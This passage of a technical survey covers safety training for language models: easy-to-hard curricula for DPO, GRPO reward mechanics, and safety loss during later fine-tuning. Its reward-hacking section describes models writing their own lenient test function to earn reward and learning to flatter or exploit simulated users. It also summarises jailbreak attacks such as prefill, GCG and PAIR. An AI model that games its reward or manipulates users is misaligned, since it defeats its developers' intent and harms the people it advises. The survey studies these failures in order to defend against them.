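after which $c(t)$ stays at 1. Take $c_0 = 0.1$ and 1,000 ranked preference pairs. The model starts with the easiest 100. A quarter of the way through, the formula gives $\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.25 + 0.01} \approx 0.51$, so about 510 pairs are eligible.

| Share of the schedule completed | Eligible data, square-root schedule | Eligible data, linear schedule |
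|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 71% | 55% |
| 75% | 87% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The schedule changes both when and how much the model trains on each example. Easy examples are eligible from the start, while the hardest join only at the end. If training stops at step $T$, the formula implies that each example in the easiest tenth appears about 1.8 times as often as the average example, and each one in the hardest tenth only about 0.1 times as often. Competence-based sampling is therefore partly a way of down-weighting hard examples. Platanios and colleagues limited this effect by continuing ordinary training after $T$, which they set at the point where a model without a curriculum reached about 90% of its final score.

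"Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation" (Platanios et al., 2019) reports that starting with easy examples and gradually adding harder ones cut training time by up to 70% and improved translation by up to 2.2 points of BLEU, a standard score for overlap with reference translations. The paper measures difficulty by sentence length or word rarity, and each measure ranks the examples identically for every model. That may be good enough for translation, but a prompt's length is a poor predictor of whether a particular model will refuse it.

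### Stages and a moving reference model

Curri-DPO, a 2024 method, orders preference pairs from easy to hard. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it, a pair is easy when raters scored the chosen response far above the rejected one, so a pair with scores of 9 and 2 comes before a pair with 7 and 6. Each training stage uses its own bucket of pairs in random order, and the resulting model becomes the reference model for the next stage. A related method, sDPO, also trains on the data in successive chunks.

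Updating the reference model changes the training objective. In ordinary DPO, pairs that the model has learned to order correctly lose weight in the gradient, and some of that learning carries over to similar pairs it has not seen yet. After an update, the model and its reference are identical again, so every pair returns to its initial weight.

The update also loosens DPO's restraint on the model, because the model can now drift again from its new position. In principle, three stages could move it about three times as far from the original model as one stage. If a staged method beats ordinary DPO, some of its advantage may therefore come from the updates, regardless of the order of the pairs.

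### Staged-Competence

Kumar and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method for safety training that they call Staged-Competence. It works as follows.

1. The model writes one response $\hat{y}_i$ to each training prompt, before any safety training.
2. A small sentence encoder turns that response, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ into embeddings. The preference alignment margin is the difference between two similarities:

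$$m_i = \operatorname{sim}(\hat{y}_i, y_w) - \operatorname{sim}(\hat{y}_i, y_l)$$

3. The algorithm ranks the pairs from the largest margin (easiest) to the smallest (hardest) and splits them into three buckets.
4. It runs DPO on the easiest bucket, using the square-root schedule with $c_0 = 0.01$ to bring in the harder pairs of that bucket gradually.
5. The trained model becomes the new reference, and the algorithm moves on to the next bucket.

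Suppose the model answers the burglary request with usable advice. Its response might have a similarity of 0.35 to the chosen refusal and 0.75 to the rejected answer. The margin is then −0.40, and the pair probably goes in the last bucket. If the model had hedged and the similarities were 0.60 and 0.50, the margin would be +0.10 and the pair would come earlier.

The team trained each model on about 7,400 pairs from a cleaned collection of 10,931, which excluded pairs with the wrong kind of label. They used stripped versions of three chat models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and trained each with three random seeds. They set the number of buckets to three using a validation set that was kept out of the final results.

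Three sets of harmful requests unlike the training prompts served as the main test: AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. Averaged over models and benchmarks, standard DPO left a harmful response rate of 23.5% and Staged-Competence one of 9.9%, a reduction of 13.6 percentage points. The team also ran five jailbreak attacks:

- Prefill starts the model's answer with the first 20 tokens of a harmful one.
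- GCG, BEAST and an adaptive random search each add an optimised string of tokens to the request.
- PAIR has a second language model keep rewriting the request after each refusal.

The average attack success rate over the five attacks fell 16.5 percentage points, from 37.4% to 20.9%. These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper and replace the earlier headline reductions of 16% and 20%.

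The improvement varied widely between models. On Yi, the average attack success rate fell from 30.8% to 8.8%. On Llama, it fell only from 33.6% to 22.7%, and the two methods' results under PAIR were within one standard deviation of each other. Even with the curriculum, almost a third of attacks on Qwen succeeded.

Kumar and colleagues stress that the gain was largest for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. The harmful response rate fell by 22.2 points for rare kinds, from 29.7% to 7.5%, and by 12.1 points for common kinds, from 16.5% to 4.4%. But both rates fell by about three quarters, so the drop in points was larger for rare kinds because their rate started higher.

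Over-refusal on XSTest stayed between 0% and 1.1%. It was just as low after standard DPO, so the curriculum did not affect it. MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

Two of the researchers checked the automatic judge by labelling 200 responses by hand without seeing its labels. The judge's labels matched theirs on 93% of the responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge had missed a harmful response. The reported rates of harmful responses are therefore probably a little too low for every method.

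### How much of the gain comes from order

Kumar and colleagues compared five training methods on the same data, and four of them form a rough two-by-two design. The figures are harmful response rates averaged over the three models and three benchmarks.

| | One stage, fixed reference | Three stages, updated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 23.5% (standard DPO) | 19.1% (Curri-DPO) |
| Competence-based sampling | 13.9% | 9.9% (Staged-Competence) |

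Competence-based sampling lowered the rate by 9 to 10 points, both with and without staged updates to the reference model. Those updates lowered it by 4 to 5 points under either sampling method. Competence-based sampling alone therefore produced about two thirds of the total gain.

Only part of that gain should be credited to order, because the square-root schedule also samples easy pairs more often. If it runs for all of a single-stage training run, about 56% of the samples come from the easiest third of the pairs and 11% from the hardest third. The fifth method avoids this problem by going through the pairs in a fixed order from easy to hard, with one reference model throughout. It reached 19.3%, which is 4.2 points better than random order and the best estimate here of the effect of order alone. The other 5.4 points that competence-based sampling gained may come from the extra repetition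 of easy pairs, the random mixing within each batch, or both.

The effect of the reference updates is also hard to isolate, because Curri-DPO combines them with an easy-to-hard order. It was not compared with a run that used reference updates and randomly filled buckets. None of the five methods was tested from hard to easy either, which would have shown whether the direction matters or only the grouping of similar pairs.

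The averages also depend heavily on one model:

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Competence-based sampling | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| Curri-DPO | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Competence-based sampling halved the harmful rate on Qwen. The plain fixed order did slightly better than competence-based sampling on Llama, and Curri-DPO nearly matched it on Yi. The combined method did best on all three models, which is fairly good evidence that it works, but the evidence about which part is responsible for the improvement is weaker.

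Two further measurements may be side effects of the moving reference rather than explanations for the results, since a model that can drift further from its starting point should show larger values on both. Under Staged-Competence, the gap in DPO reward between safe and unsafe responses grew to about 2.5 times its size under standard DPO. Staged-Competence also suppressed the tokens of harmful answers about three times as strongly, well beyond the opening words, which would help explain its resistance to prefill attacks.

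### Less data, other data and models that are already safe

The team also tested whether a curriculum can make up for fewer examples. The table shows average harmful response rates on the same three benchmarks, this time from a single run per setting.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all the data | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of the data | 12.3% | 46.0% |
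| Staged-Competence, 75% of the data | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Staged-Competence, all the data | 11.4% | 4.0% |

On both models, Staged-Competence trained on 75% of the pairs beat standard DPO trained on all of them. With 50% of the pairs, it still beat standard DPO on Llama but did much worse on Qwen. The team did not report results for standard DPO on 75% of the pairs, so it is unclear how much the remaining quarter contributed to standard DPO's performance.

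Single runs are also unreliable here. The full-data result for Qwen, from one run, was 4.0%, while the average over three seeds in the main experiment was 13.3%. The single run had slightly more training data, but luck probably explains part of the difference. The claim that the curriculum helps larger models more also relies on one run per model size, with an advantage over standard DPO of 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion.

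On 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails, a larger and noisier source, Staged-Competence lowered the harmful rate from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. Standard DPO on the smaller, cleaner collection, in random order, had lowered the same Llama model's rate to 22.2%. The choice of dataset therefore mattered far more for that model than the order of the pairs.

All of these models started without safeguards. When Kumar and colleagues used the original releases, standard DPO left little to improve, with harmful response rates between 0.0% and 6.7% across the nine combinations of model and benchmark and an average of 2.1%. Staged-Competence averaged 1.3%, and its largest improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%, on SORRY-Bench with Llama. The team reads this as confirmation that the method also works on models with safety training. The results are consistent with that, but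 the differences are small and each comes from a single run. Jailbreak attacks would have left more room for a difference to appear, but the team reported only the plain benchmarks for these models.

### Whether the margin measures difficulty

The preference alignment margin takes little compute, but it is a weak proxy for how hard a pair is to learn because a sentence encoder measures general similarity in topic and wording. A refusal that discusses burglary at length may be encoded close to a burglary guide, while a one-line refusal is encoded far from both. The encoder used here also reads only the first 256 tokens of a response, so it can miss compliance that follows an opening warning.

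The three models had lost their safeguards, and before training they gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the benchmark requests. If they behaved similarly on the training prompts, most of their own responses were harmful, and the margin mainly ranked one harmful response against another. Some of the differences between these responses may be stylistic. The margin is also noisy because it rests on one sampled response per prompt.

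These problems make it harder to attribute the models' improvement to learning easy cases before hard ones. They don't invalidate the results, since even a poor ranking might help, for instance by keeping confusing pairs out of the early stages. The team has not tested whether a better encoder would produce a better order.

### Difficulty without usefulness

Even a perfect measure of difficulty could produce a bad curriculum. According to *Difficulty Is Not Enough*, by Jiang, Han and colleagues, a pretrained model has often already learned the easiest examples, so starting with them wastes training time. Difficulty scores also can't separate informative hard examples from noise, so the noise is concentrated in the last part of training.

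Their method, DUCL (Difficulty-Utility Curriculum Learning), scores both properties. It represents what the model already knows as a distribution $\mu$ of embedded examples and the target task as another distribution $\nu$. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is, roughly, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. Write $\mu + x$ for the model's distribution after a small pull towards example $x$. Then

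$$D(x) = W_2(\mu + x,\, \mu), \qquad U(x) = W_2(\mu, \nu) - W_2(\mu + x,\, \nu), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \frac{D(x)}{U(x)}$$

Difficulty $D$ is how far learning an example would move the model, and utility $U$ is how much closer that would bring it to the target. Each example's score is its difficulty divided by its utility, and lower scores come first. If two examples have a difficulty of 0.02 but utilities of 0.01 and 0.001, their scores are 2 and 20, so the first comes much earlier. Training then draws from a gradually widening window of the ranking, much as competence-based sampling does.

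Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and averaged its scores on seven tests of reasoning and general ability. The model averaged 53.8 when trained in random order and 52.8 when trained from easy to hard, with difficulty measured by perplexity (how badly the model predicts the text). With DUCL it averaged 55.2, only half a point more than before fine-tuning.

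The evidence that a difficulty-only order did harm is weak. Two of the seven tests are competitions with 30 problems each, and the model trained in perplexity order solved three fewer of those problems in total than the one trained in random order. Without these two tests, the perplexity order would have been slightly ahead. In a larger experiment with 20 billion tokens of further pretraining, the perplexity order scored 32.3, compared with 31.7 for random order and 33.6 for DUCL. The results therefore support adding utility more strongly than they support the claim that difficulty alone does harm. Neither experiment involved safety data, and a safety version would need a target distribution of good behaviour, which is harder to specify than a set of mathematics problems.

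### The mixed record of curricula elsewhere

Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *Level Up* that curriculum learning "has not gained widespread acceptance" in machine learning. They list negative results, including studies in which it gave no benefit on clean or very large datasets. Curricula have helped mostly on small or noisy datasets. Safety preference data is often both, so it may be one of the better places to try a curriculum.

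Inamdar and colleagues suspect that poor measures of difficulty are part of the problem. They rank models from weakest to strongest and look for transitional problems, which every model below some level fails and every model at or above it solves. With five models, a problem with the pattern fail, fail, solve, solve, solve is at the third model's level. They discard a problem with the pattern fail, solve, fail, solve, solve, because the second model may have solved it by luck.

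They then trained on these problems in different orders. In grade-school mathematics and chess, going from easy to hard beat random order, and going from hard to easy generally did worse than random. This tests the effect of order more cleanly than most experiments do, because the problems come from the same restricted set each time. Applying the method to safety would first require a series of models that are steadily harder to misuse, and a stronger model is not always safer.

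However, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of reasoning, found that no schedule was consistently better than random order. The study trained six models with up to nine billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, where difficulty depends on the structure of the solution. It tested easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules with a fixed number of training updates, using both SFT and reinforcement learning. On arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps, for example, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 3% to 27% with random order and 28% with a curriculum. The paper notes that a curriculum might still speed up training without changing the final result.

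Results from pretraining are more favourable but inconsistent. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three curricula had used up to their best point and shuffled it, to separate the effect of order from that of selection. Models trained on the shuffled data beat those trained on a random sample of the full dataset, so selection helped. Models that saw the same data in curriculum order did better still, so order helped too. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which covers models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the effect was strongest in the smallest models. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite trend, although in a very different kind of training.

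### Do hard examples argue against starting easy?

Training on harder prompts lowered ASR in some of the experiments on selection, but this doesn't conflict with starting on easy ones, because the selection and ordering experiments changed different things. Gupta and colleagues changed which prompts the model saw and kept the target responses fixed, while Kumar and colleagues gave every method the same pool of pairs and changed when, and in some cases how often, the model saw each one. Neither team tried combining the two approaches, but a developer could do so by dropping the prompts a model already handles and then training on the rest from easy to hard.

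"Hard" also covers different ranges of difficulty in the two experiments. In the selection experiment, the harder half of the prompts included some that the larger Llama model answered safely about nine times out of ten. A model without safeguards rarely answers any harmful prompt safely that often, and many of those prompts might count as easy for it.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* conflicts more directly with mining hard prompts, because both make claims about selection. It got its best results by discarding the hardest 19% to 36% of preference pairs. However, the rule for mining hard prompts also excludes those that the model always fails. The useful hard examples seem to be those on which the model sometimes succeeds. A curriculum would have to re-score the pool during training to keep finding them, since examples the model fails at first may become easy later. Staged-Competence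 computes its margins only once, before training starts.

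## Selecting and ordering by reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, and each one receives a reward. Developers can rank the responses by reward and train on the best. They can also compare the rewards of several responses to one prompt to see whether the model can still learn from that prompt.

### Ranking finished responses

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, describes the simplest version of selection by reward, rejection sampling fine-tuning. The model answers each question several times, a filter keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on them with SFT. Sampling from the current model instead of the starting one made little difference early in training but gave clearly better results later, when the two models differed more.

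Safety prompts have no answer key, so researchers use a judge's score instead. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a project on defending against jailbreaks, sampled several responses to each jailbreak prompt, discarded those that complied, and kept the refusal with the highest quality score as the SFT target. Gupta and colleagues instead chose at random among the rollouts that passed their judges. Taking the top-scoring response relies more heavily on the judge, because responses with a quirk that the judge overrates will tend to be selected.

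### How GRPO learns from a group

Most of the work on choosing prompts by reward concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same prompt instead. If the $G$ rollouts have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

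$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a jailbreak prompt, and a judge gives a reward of 1 to the two safe ones and 0 to the six harmful ones. The mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each safe rollout has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each harmful one has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages add up to zero, so the two safe rollouts have as much total weight as the six harmful ones.

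For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived how strongly a prompt pushes the model. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts earn the reward, the first update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average change to the model's parameters that would make the rewarded rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the unrewarded ones. The standard deviation $\sigma$ therefore sets the strength of the update. For groups of eight:

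| Rewarded rollouts | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not | Strength $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success has a large advantage, but a prompt's total effect on the update is largest when its group splits evenly between successes and failures. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts with nearly uniform results. The division does increase their relative effect, but evenly split groups still have a larger one. For a group of eight with one success, the effect rises from 44% to 66% of that of an evenly split group.

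### Groups with equal rewards

If all eight rollouts are safe, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are harmful. GRPO therefore cannot tell a prompt that the model has mastered from one on which it always fails. If each rollout is safe with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group gives a signal is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.05$ and only 8% at $p = 0.01$, so most of the learning comes from prompts with middling success rates. Bay and Yearick used the recorded success rates of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate how many groups would give no signal. They calculated 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64.

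*DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, deals with this through dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts until it has filled the batch with mixed groups. Adding it to the team's other changes raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single addition. Gupta and colleagues' eligibility rule is nearly the same filter, but they applied it once before training, while dynamic sampling applies it at every step, using the current model.

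*Reinforce-Ada* (2025), however, points out that discarding uniform groups narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, because hard prompts rarely produce a mixed group when the group size is fixed. It proposes giving hard prompts more rollouts instead.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that, on the hard prompts that pass the filter, the model mainly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled and learns less about the right one. A rare correct rollout is almost always in a mixed group already, so the filter barely changes the average advantage of correct rollouts. Most incorrect rollouts are in uniform groups, where their advantage is zero, so removing those groups makes the average push against incorrect rollouts much stronger. In safety training, the model could learn to avoid particular harmful answers without learning what a good response looks like.

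### When every rollout is unsafe

A uniform group is harmless if the model already refuses every time, but in safety training many groups are uniform because every response is unsafe. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, using harmful prompts and a safe-or-unsafe reward. In half of the groups, all eight responses were unsafe, so the prompts that most needed correcting often had no effect on the policy.

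On difficult prompts, the unsafe responses also became more varied during training. The team traces this to an entropy bonus, a common extra term that rewards variety. Once the advantages vanish, only this bonus and the penalty for drifting remain. When the two have equal weights, as in the team's experiments, the optimal probabilities of the unsafe responses are proportional to the square roots of their original probabilities. Two harmful answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% would move to 67% and 33%, and the model would be no safer. This second problem depends on the bonus, which the original GRPO objective does not include.

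Chen and colleagues' remedy, Beacon, makes four changes:

- It pairs the rollout with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, then trains on the 75% of pairs with the widest gaps.
- For each harmful prompt, it adds an SFT loss on a safe reference response, which works even when every rollout is unsafe.
- It rewards responses to harmful prompts for safety alone. For harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of two numbers: the safety score, and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores.
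- It penalises drift from the original model, with an extra penalty that applies only on harmless prompts.

The reward for harmless prompts discourages needless refusals. A refusal that scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty gets a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.9.

The team trained several models and compared Beacon with other methods. The table shows two of the models. The harmful rate here is the average share of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. ThinkSafe is a supervised method, and Beacon reuses its training prompts and reference responses.

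| Training | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Qwen3-8B: over-refusal | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: harmful | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 0.4% | 52.0% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 20.0% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 1.6% |
| Beacon | 2.1% | 1.2% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

On Qwen, supervised training achieved most of the improvement without reinforcement learning. On the DeepSeek model, GRPO reduced harm more than supervised training did, but it made the model refuse a quarter of harmless prompts. Only the combination of the two avoided both excess harm and excess refusals. Three general-purpose fixes for vanishing advantages did no better than plain GRPO on Qwen, with about 21% of responses harmful. Evidently, restoring some training signal is not enough if that signal doesn't favour safe responses.

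It is less clear which part of Beacon matters most. Adding reference responses to the pair filter raised the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%, and Chen and colleagues credit the references with recovering the missing signal. But the filter reached 50.4% without references when the team combined it with the new rewards and the harmless-prompt penalty. The evidence on over-refusal is clearer. The rate was 14.4% without the new rewards or the penalty, 7.8% without only the rewards, 6.6% without only the penalty, and 1.2% with all the components.

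Markasserithodi and colleagues found the same lack of contrast with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused nearly all of about 800 plain harmful requests and complied with nearly all of about 800 disguised ones. GRPO still raised its refusal rate on the disguised requests from 0% to 48%, presumably because a few groups contained both refusals and compliant responses. The team then used the best refusals as SFT targets to make the model refuse more consistently.

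### Scheduling over several rewards

A single reward can hide a conflict. A response may score 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another 5 for both, yet the totals are the same. In work presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Liu, Huo and colleagues, in *MRACL*, kept the scores separate when deciding which prompts to train on next. (They are a different team from the one behind Pharmacist.)

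Before training, the model answers each prompt four times, and a larger model scores the answers on every objective. The averages form a reward vector $R_i$ for prompt $i$. The mean of all these vectors, $\bar{R}$, serves as a rough estimate of the model's current ability. At step $t$ of $T$, each prompt has a priority score, and lower scores come first:

$$\text{SP}_i = \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)\lVert R_i - \bar{R}\rVert + \frac{t}{T}\cdot\frac{\lVert R_i - R_{\min}\rVert}{\cos^2\theta_i + \epsilon} - \gamma E_i$$

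The distance from $\bar{R}$ dominates early in training and favours prompts that match the model's ability. The middle term dominates later and favours prompts that still score close to the minimum $R_{\min}$ and whose scores are balanced, as measured by $\theta_i$, the angle between the prompt's vector and the direct line from the lowest scores to the highest. $E_i$ favours prompts whose rewards have recently risen, $\gamma$ sets its weight, and $\epsilon$ is a constant. The algorithm turns the priorities into sampling probabilities, with a bonus for prompts it has rarely used, and updates the vectors of the prompts in each batch.

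Suppose two prompts are scored from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and their scores have not changed recently. Training is halfway through, the model's average is (4, 4), and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. A prompt with scores of (3, 3) has a priority score of 2.1, and one with (4, 1) has 3.2. The lower priority score makes the balanced prompt more likely to come next. This preference is debatable for safety, because the prompt likely to come later has the more harmful answers.

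The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 general prompts with rewards for being truthful and helpful, expressing uncertainty and following instructions. They report that MRACL converged 2.55 times as fast as training without a curriculum and 1.62 times as fast as DUMP, the best earlier curriculum they tested. Scoring the prompts in advance took about two hours, compared with ten for a full training run. If the speed-up refers to training steps, a result that takes ten hours without a curriculum would take about four with MRACL, or six including the scoring.

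With a fixed easy-to-hard order, the model improved quickly for about 40 steps and then got worse. Reversing MRACL's schedule so that the middle term dominated first slowed training and worsened the final result. Both findings suggest that timing matters, although the rewards come from a model and may not match people's preferences.

The evidence that MRACL improves safety is weaker. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, it led on helpfulness, but its final harmlessness score was about the same as those of the closest competing methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method helps less when there are only two objectives. The harmlessness scores also appear to have been above 9 out of 10 from the start, which left little room for improvement.

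### What the reward teaches

The variance of the rewards shows whether a prompt can teach the model anything. The definition of the reward decides what it teaches.

Suppose someone reverses the judge's labels in the example group, so that the six harmful responses earn 1 and the two safe ones earn 0. The mean becomes 0.75, but the standard deviation is still 0.433. Each harmful response now has an advantage of +0.58 and each safe one −1.73. A rule that selects prompts by variance would give this prompt the same priority as before, but training on it would now make the model more harmful.

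*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar experiment. The team trained reasoning models on narrow topics, using graders that rewarded some models for accurate answers and others for inaccurate ones. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became increasingly misaligned, including outside the topic they were trained on.

A reward can also vary in ways that have little to do with safety. Markasserithodi and colleagues gave 0 for compliance and between 0.55 and 1 for a refusal, depending on its quality. If two refusals score 0.9 and six score 0.6, their advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. By GRPO's formula, groups like this give a normal training signal, although the team describes them as giving almost none after normalisation. The model learns from them how to phrase a refusal, since every response was already safe. Similarly, if all eight responses are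 harmful but some are scored as slightly less harmful on a continuous safety scale, GRPO reinforces those.

### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high reward without doing what the developer intended. The reward is a proxy for the developer's goal, and training can widen any gap between them.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) created such a gap on purpose in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 chat models with GRPO, using the predicted satisfaction of simulated users as the reward. Half the users wanted sound advice, and the other half wanted approval for bad decisions or agreement with their politics. In one example, a chat model encouraged an aspiring fashion model to take up smoking to stay thin but offered a cautious new parent healthier ways to manage stress. Harmful advice was not necessary for a high reward, since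 safe responses could also score well through their tone or personal detail.

Larger models exploited users less when the prompt cast the model as a therapist (a Spearman correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more when it cast the model as a general assistant (+0.81). Spearman correlation compares two rankings and ranges from −1 for reverse order to 1 for identical order, with 0 for no relation. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn the harmful strategy, so a good safety score before training is weak evidence that a model will not learn harmful behavior from a flawed reward.

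GRPO can amplify a hack quickly because it gives rare successes a large advantage. If seven rollouts on a hard problem fail and an eighth succeeds through a loophole, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65. Dynamic sampling would also keep the prompt because the hack makes the rewards vary, whereas it would have discarded the prompt if all eight rollouts had failed.

### Ordering prompts to delay hacking

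If hacks spread from one prompt to others, the order of the prompts could affect how soon they take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested this on programming problems. They told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its code but did not show it the function. The model could therefore write its own, more lenient version. The reward was

$$r = 0.5 \cdot [\text{compiles}] + 3 \cdot [\text{passes the real tests or its own version}]$$

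where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. An honest solution and a successful hack both earned 3.5. The team defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

The SimHack simulator predicts the onset of reward hacking without training the target model. For every prompt, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities and then adjusts them for all prompts, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The team estimated the size of these effects from ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then made predictions for a 4-billion-parameter one. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the simulator saves compute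 once it replaces about three of the larger runs.

The team compared eight orderings of the same problems. Four were standard: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last. The team designed the other four by hand and selected them because the simulator predicted that hacking would begin late. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with the designed orderings than with the standard ones. The share of correct, honest solutions before hacking began was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

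The predicted and actual onsets had a Spearman correlation of 0.79. The eight orderings fall into two distinct groups, four designed and four standard. If every designed ordering ranked above every standard one in both the predictions and the real runs, a simulator that ranked the orderings within each group at random would still average about 0.76. The result is therefore good evidence that SimHack can find safer orderings, but weak evidence that it can rank similar ones. In a separate test on eight training set-ups, which also varied the learning rate and the number of rollouts, the correlation was 0.85.

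Starting with the easiest problems led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems come late in training, when few correct solutions are available to compete with the hacks. More rollouts per prompt also made hacking start earlier, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. The proposal to give hard prompts extra rollouts would therefore help the model find loopholes as well as good answers.

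These results don't contradict the gains from Kumar and colleagues' easy-to-hard curriculum for DPO. DPO trains on fixed pairs of responses, so the model can't find a loophole of its own and be rewarded for it. SimHack would be harder to apply to reinforcement learning for safety than to code, because the simulator depends on identifying which rollouts are hacks. A program can check whether code passes the real tests, but a response that a safety judge wrongly rewards may go unnoticed.

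## Safety training before, after or mixed with other training

A curriculum arranges the examples within one training run, but most models go through several runs. Safety training can come before the others, after them or in the same mix. It often comes first by default, because a company releases a model with safety training and a customer later fine-tunes it on medical notes or code. That may be the worse order. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Ung and colleagues in which models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

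### How later training erodes safety

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety training as the first task, which leaves the model with parameters $\theta_{\text{safe}}$, and the customer's fine-tuning as the second, which moves them to $\theta^*$. The goal is to learn the new task while keeping

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

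where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on the safety data. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the customer's data. Nothing in that loss penalises a rise in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$, so the parameters can drift to values at which the model helps with burglaries again.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured this drift by fine-tuning two released chat models on three harmless tasks in a row: generating code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They used 5,000 examples of each task and tried all six possible orders. The table shows the final attack success rate (ASR) on 240 plain harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

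| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any task | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

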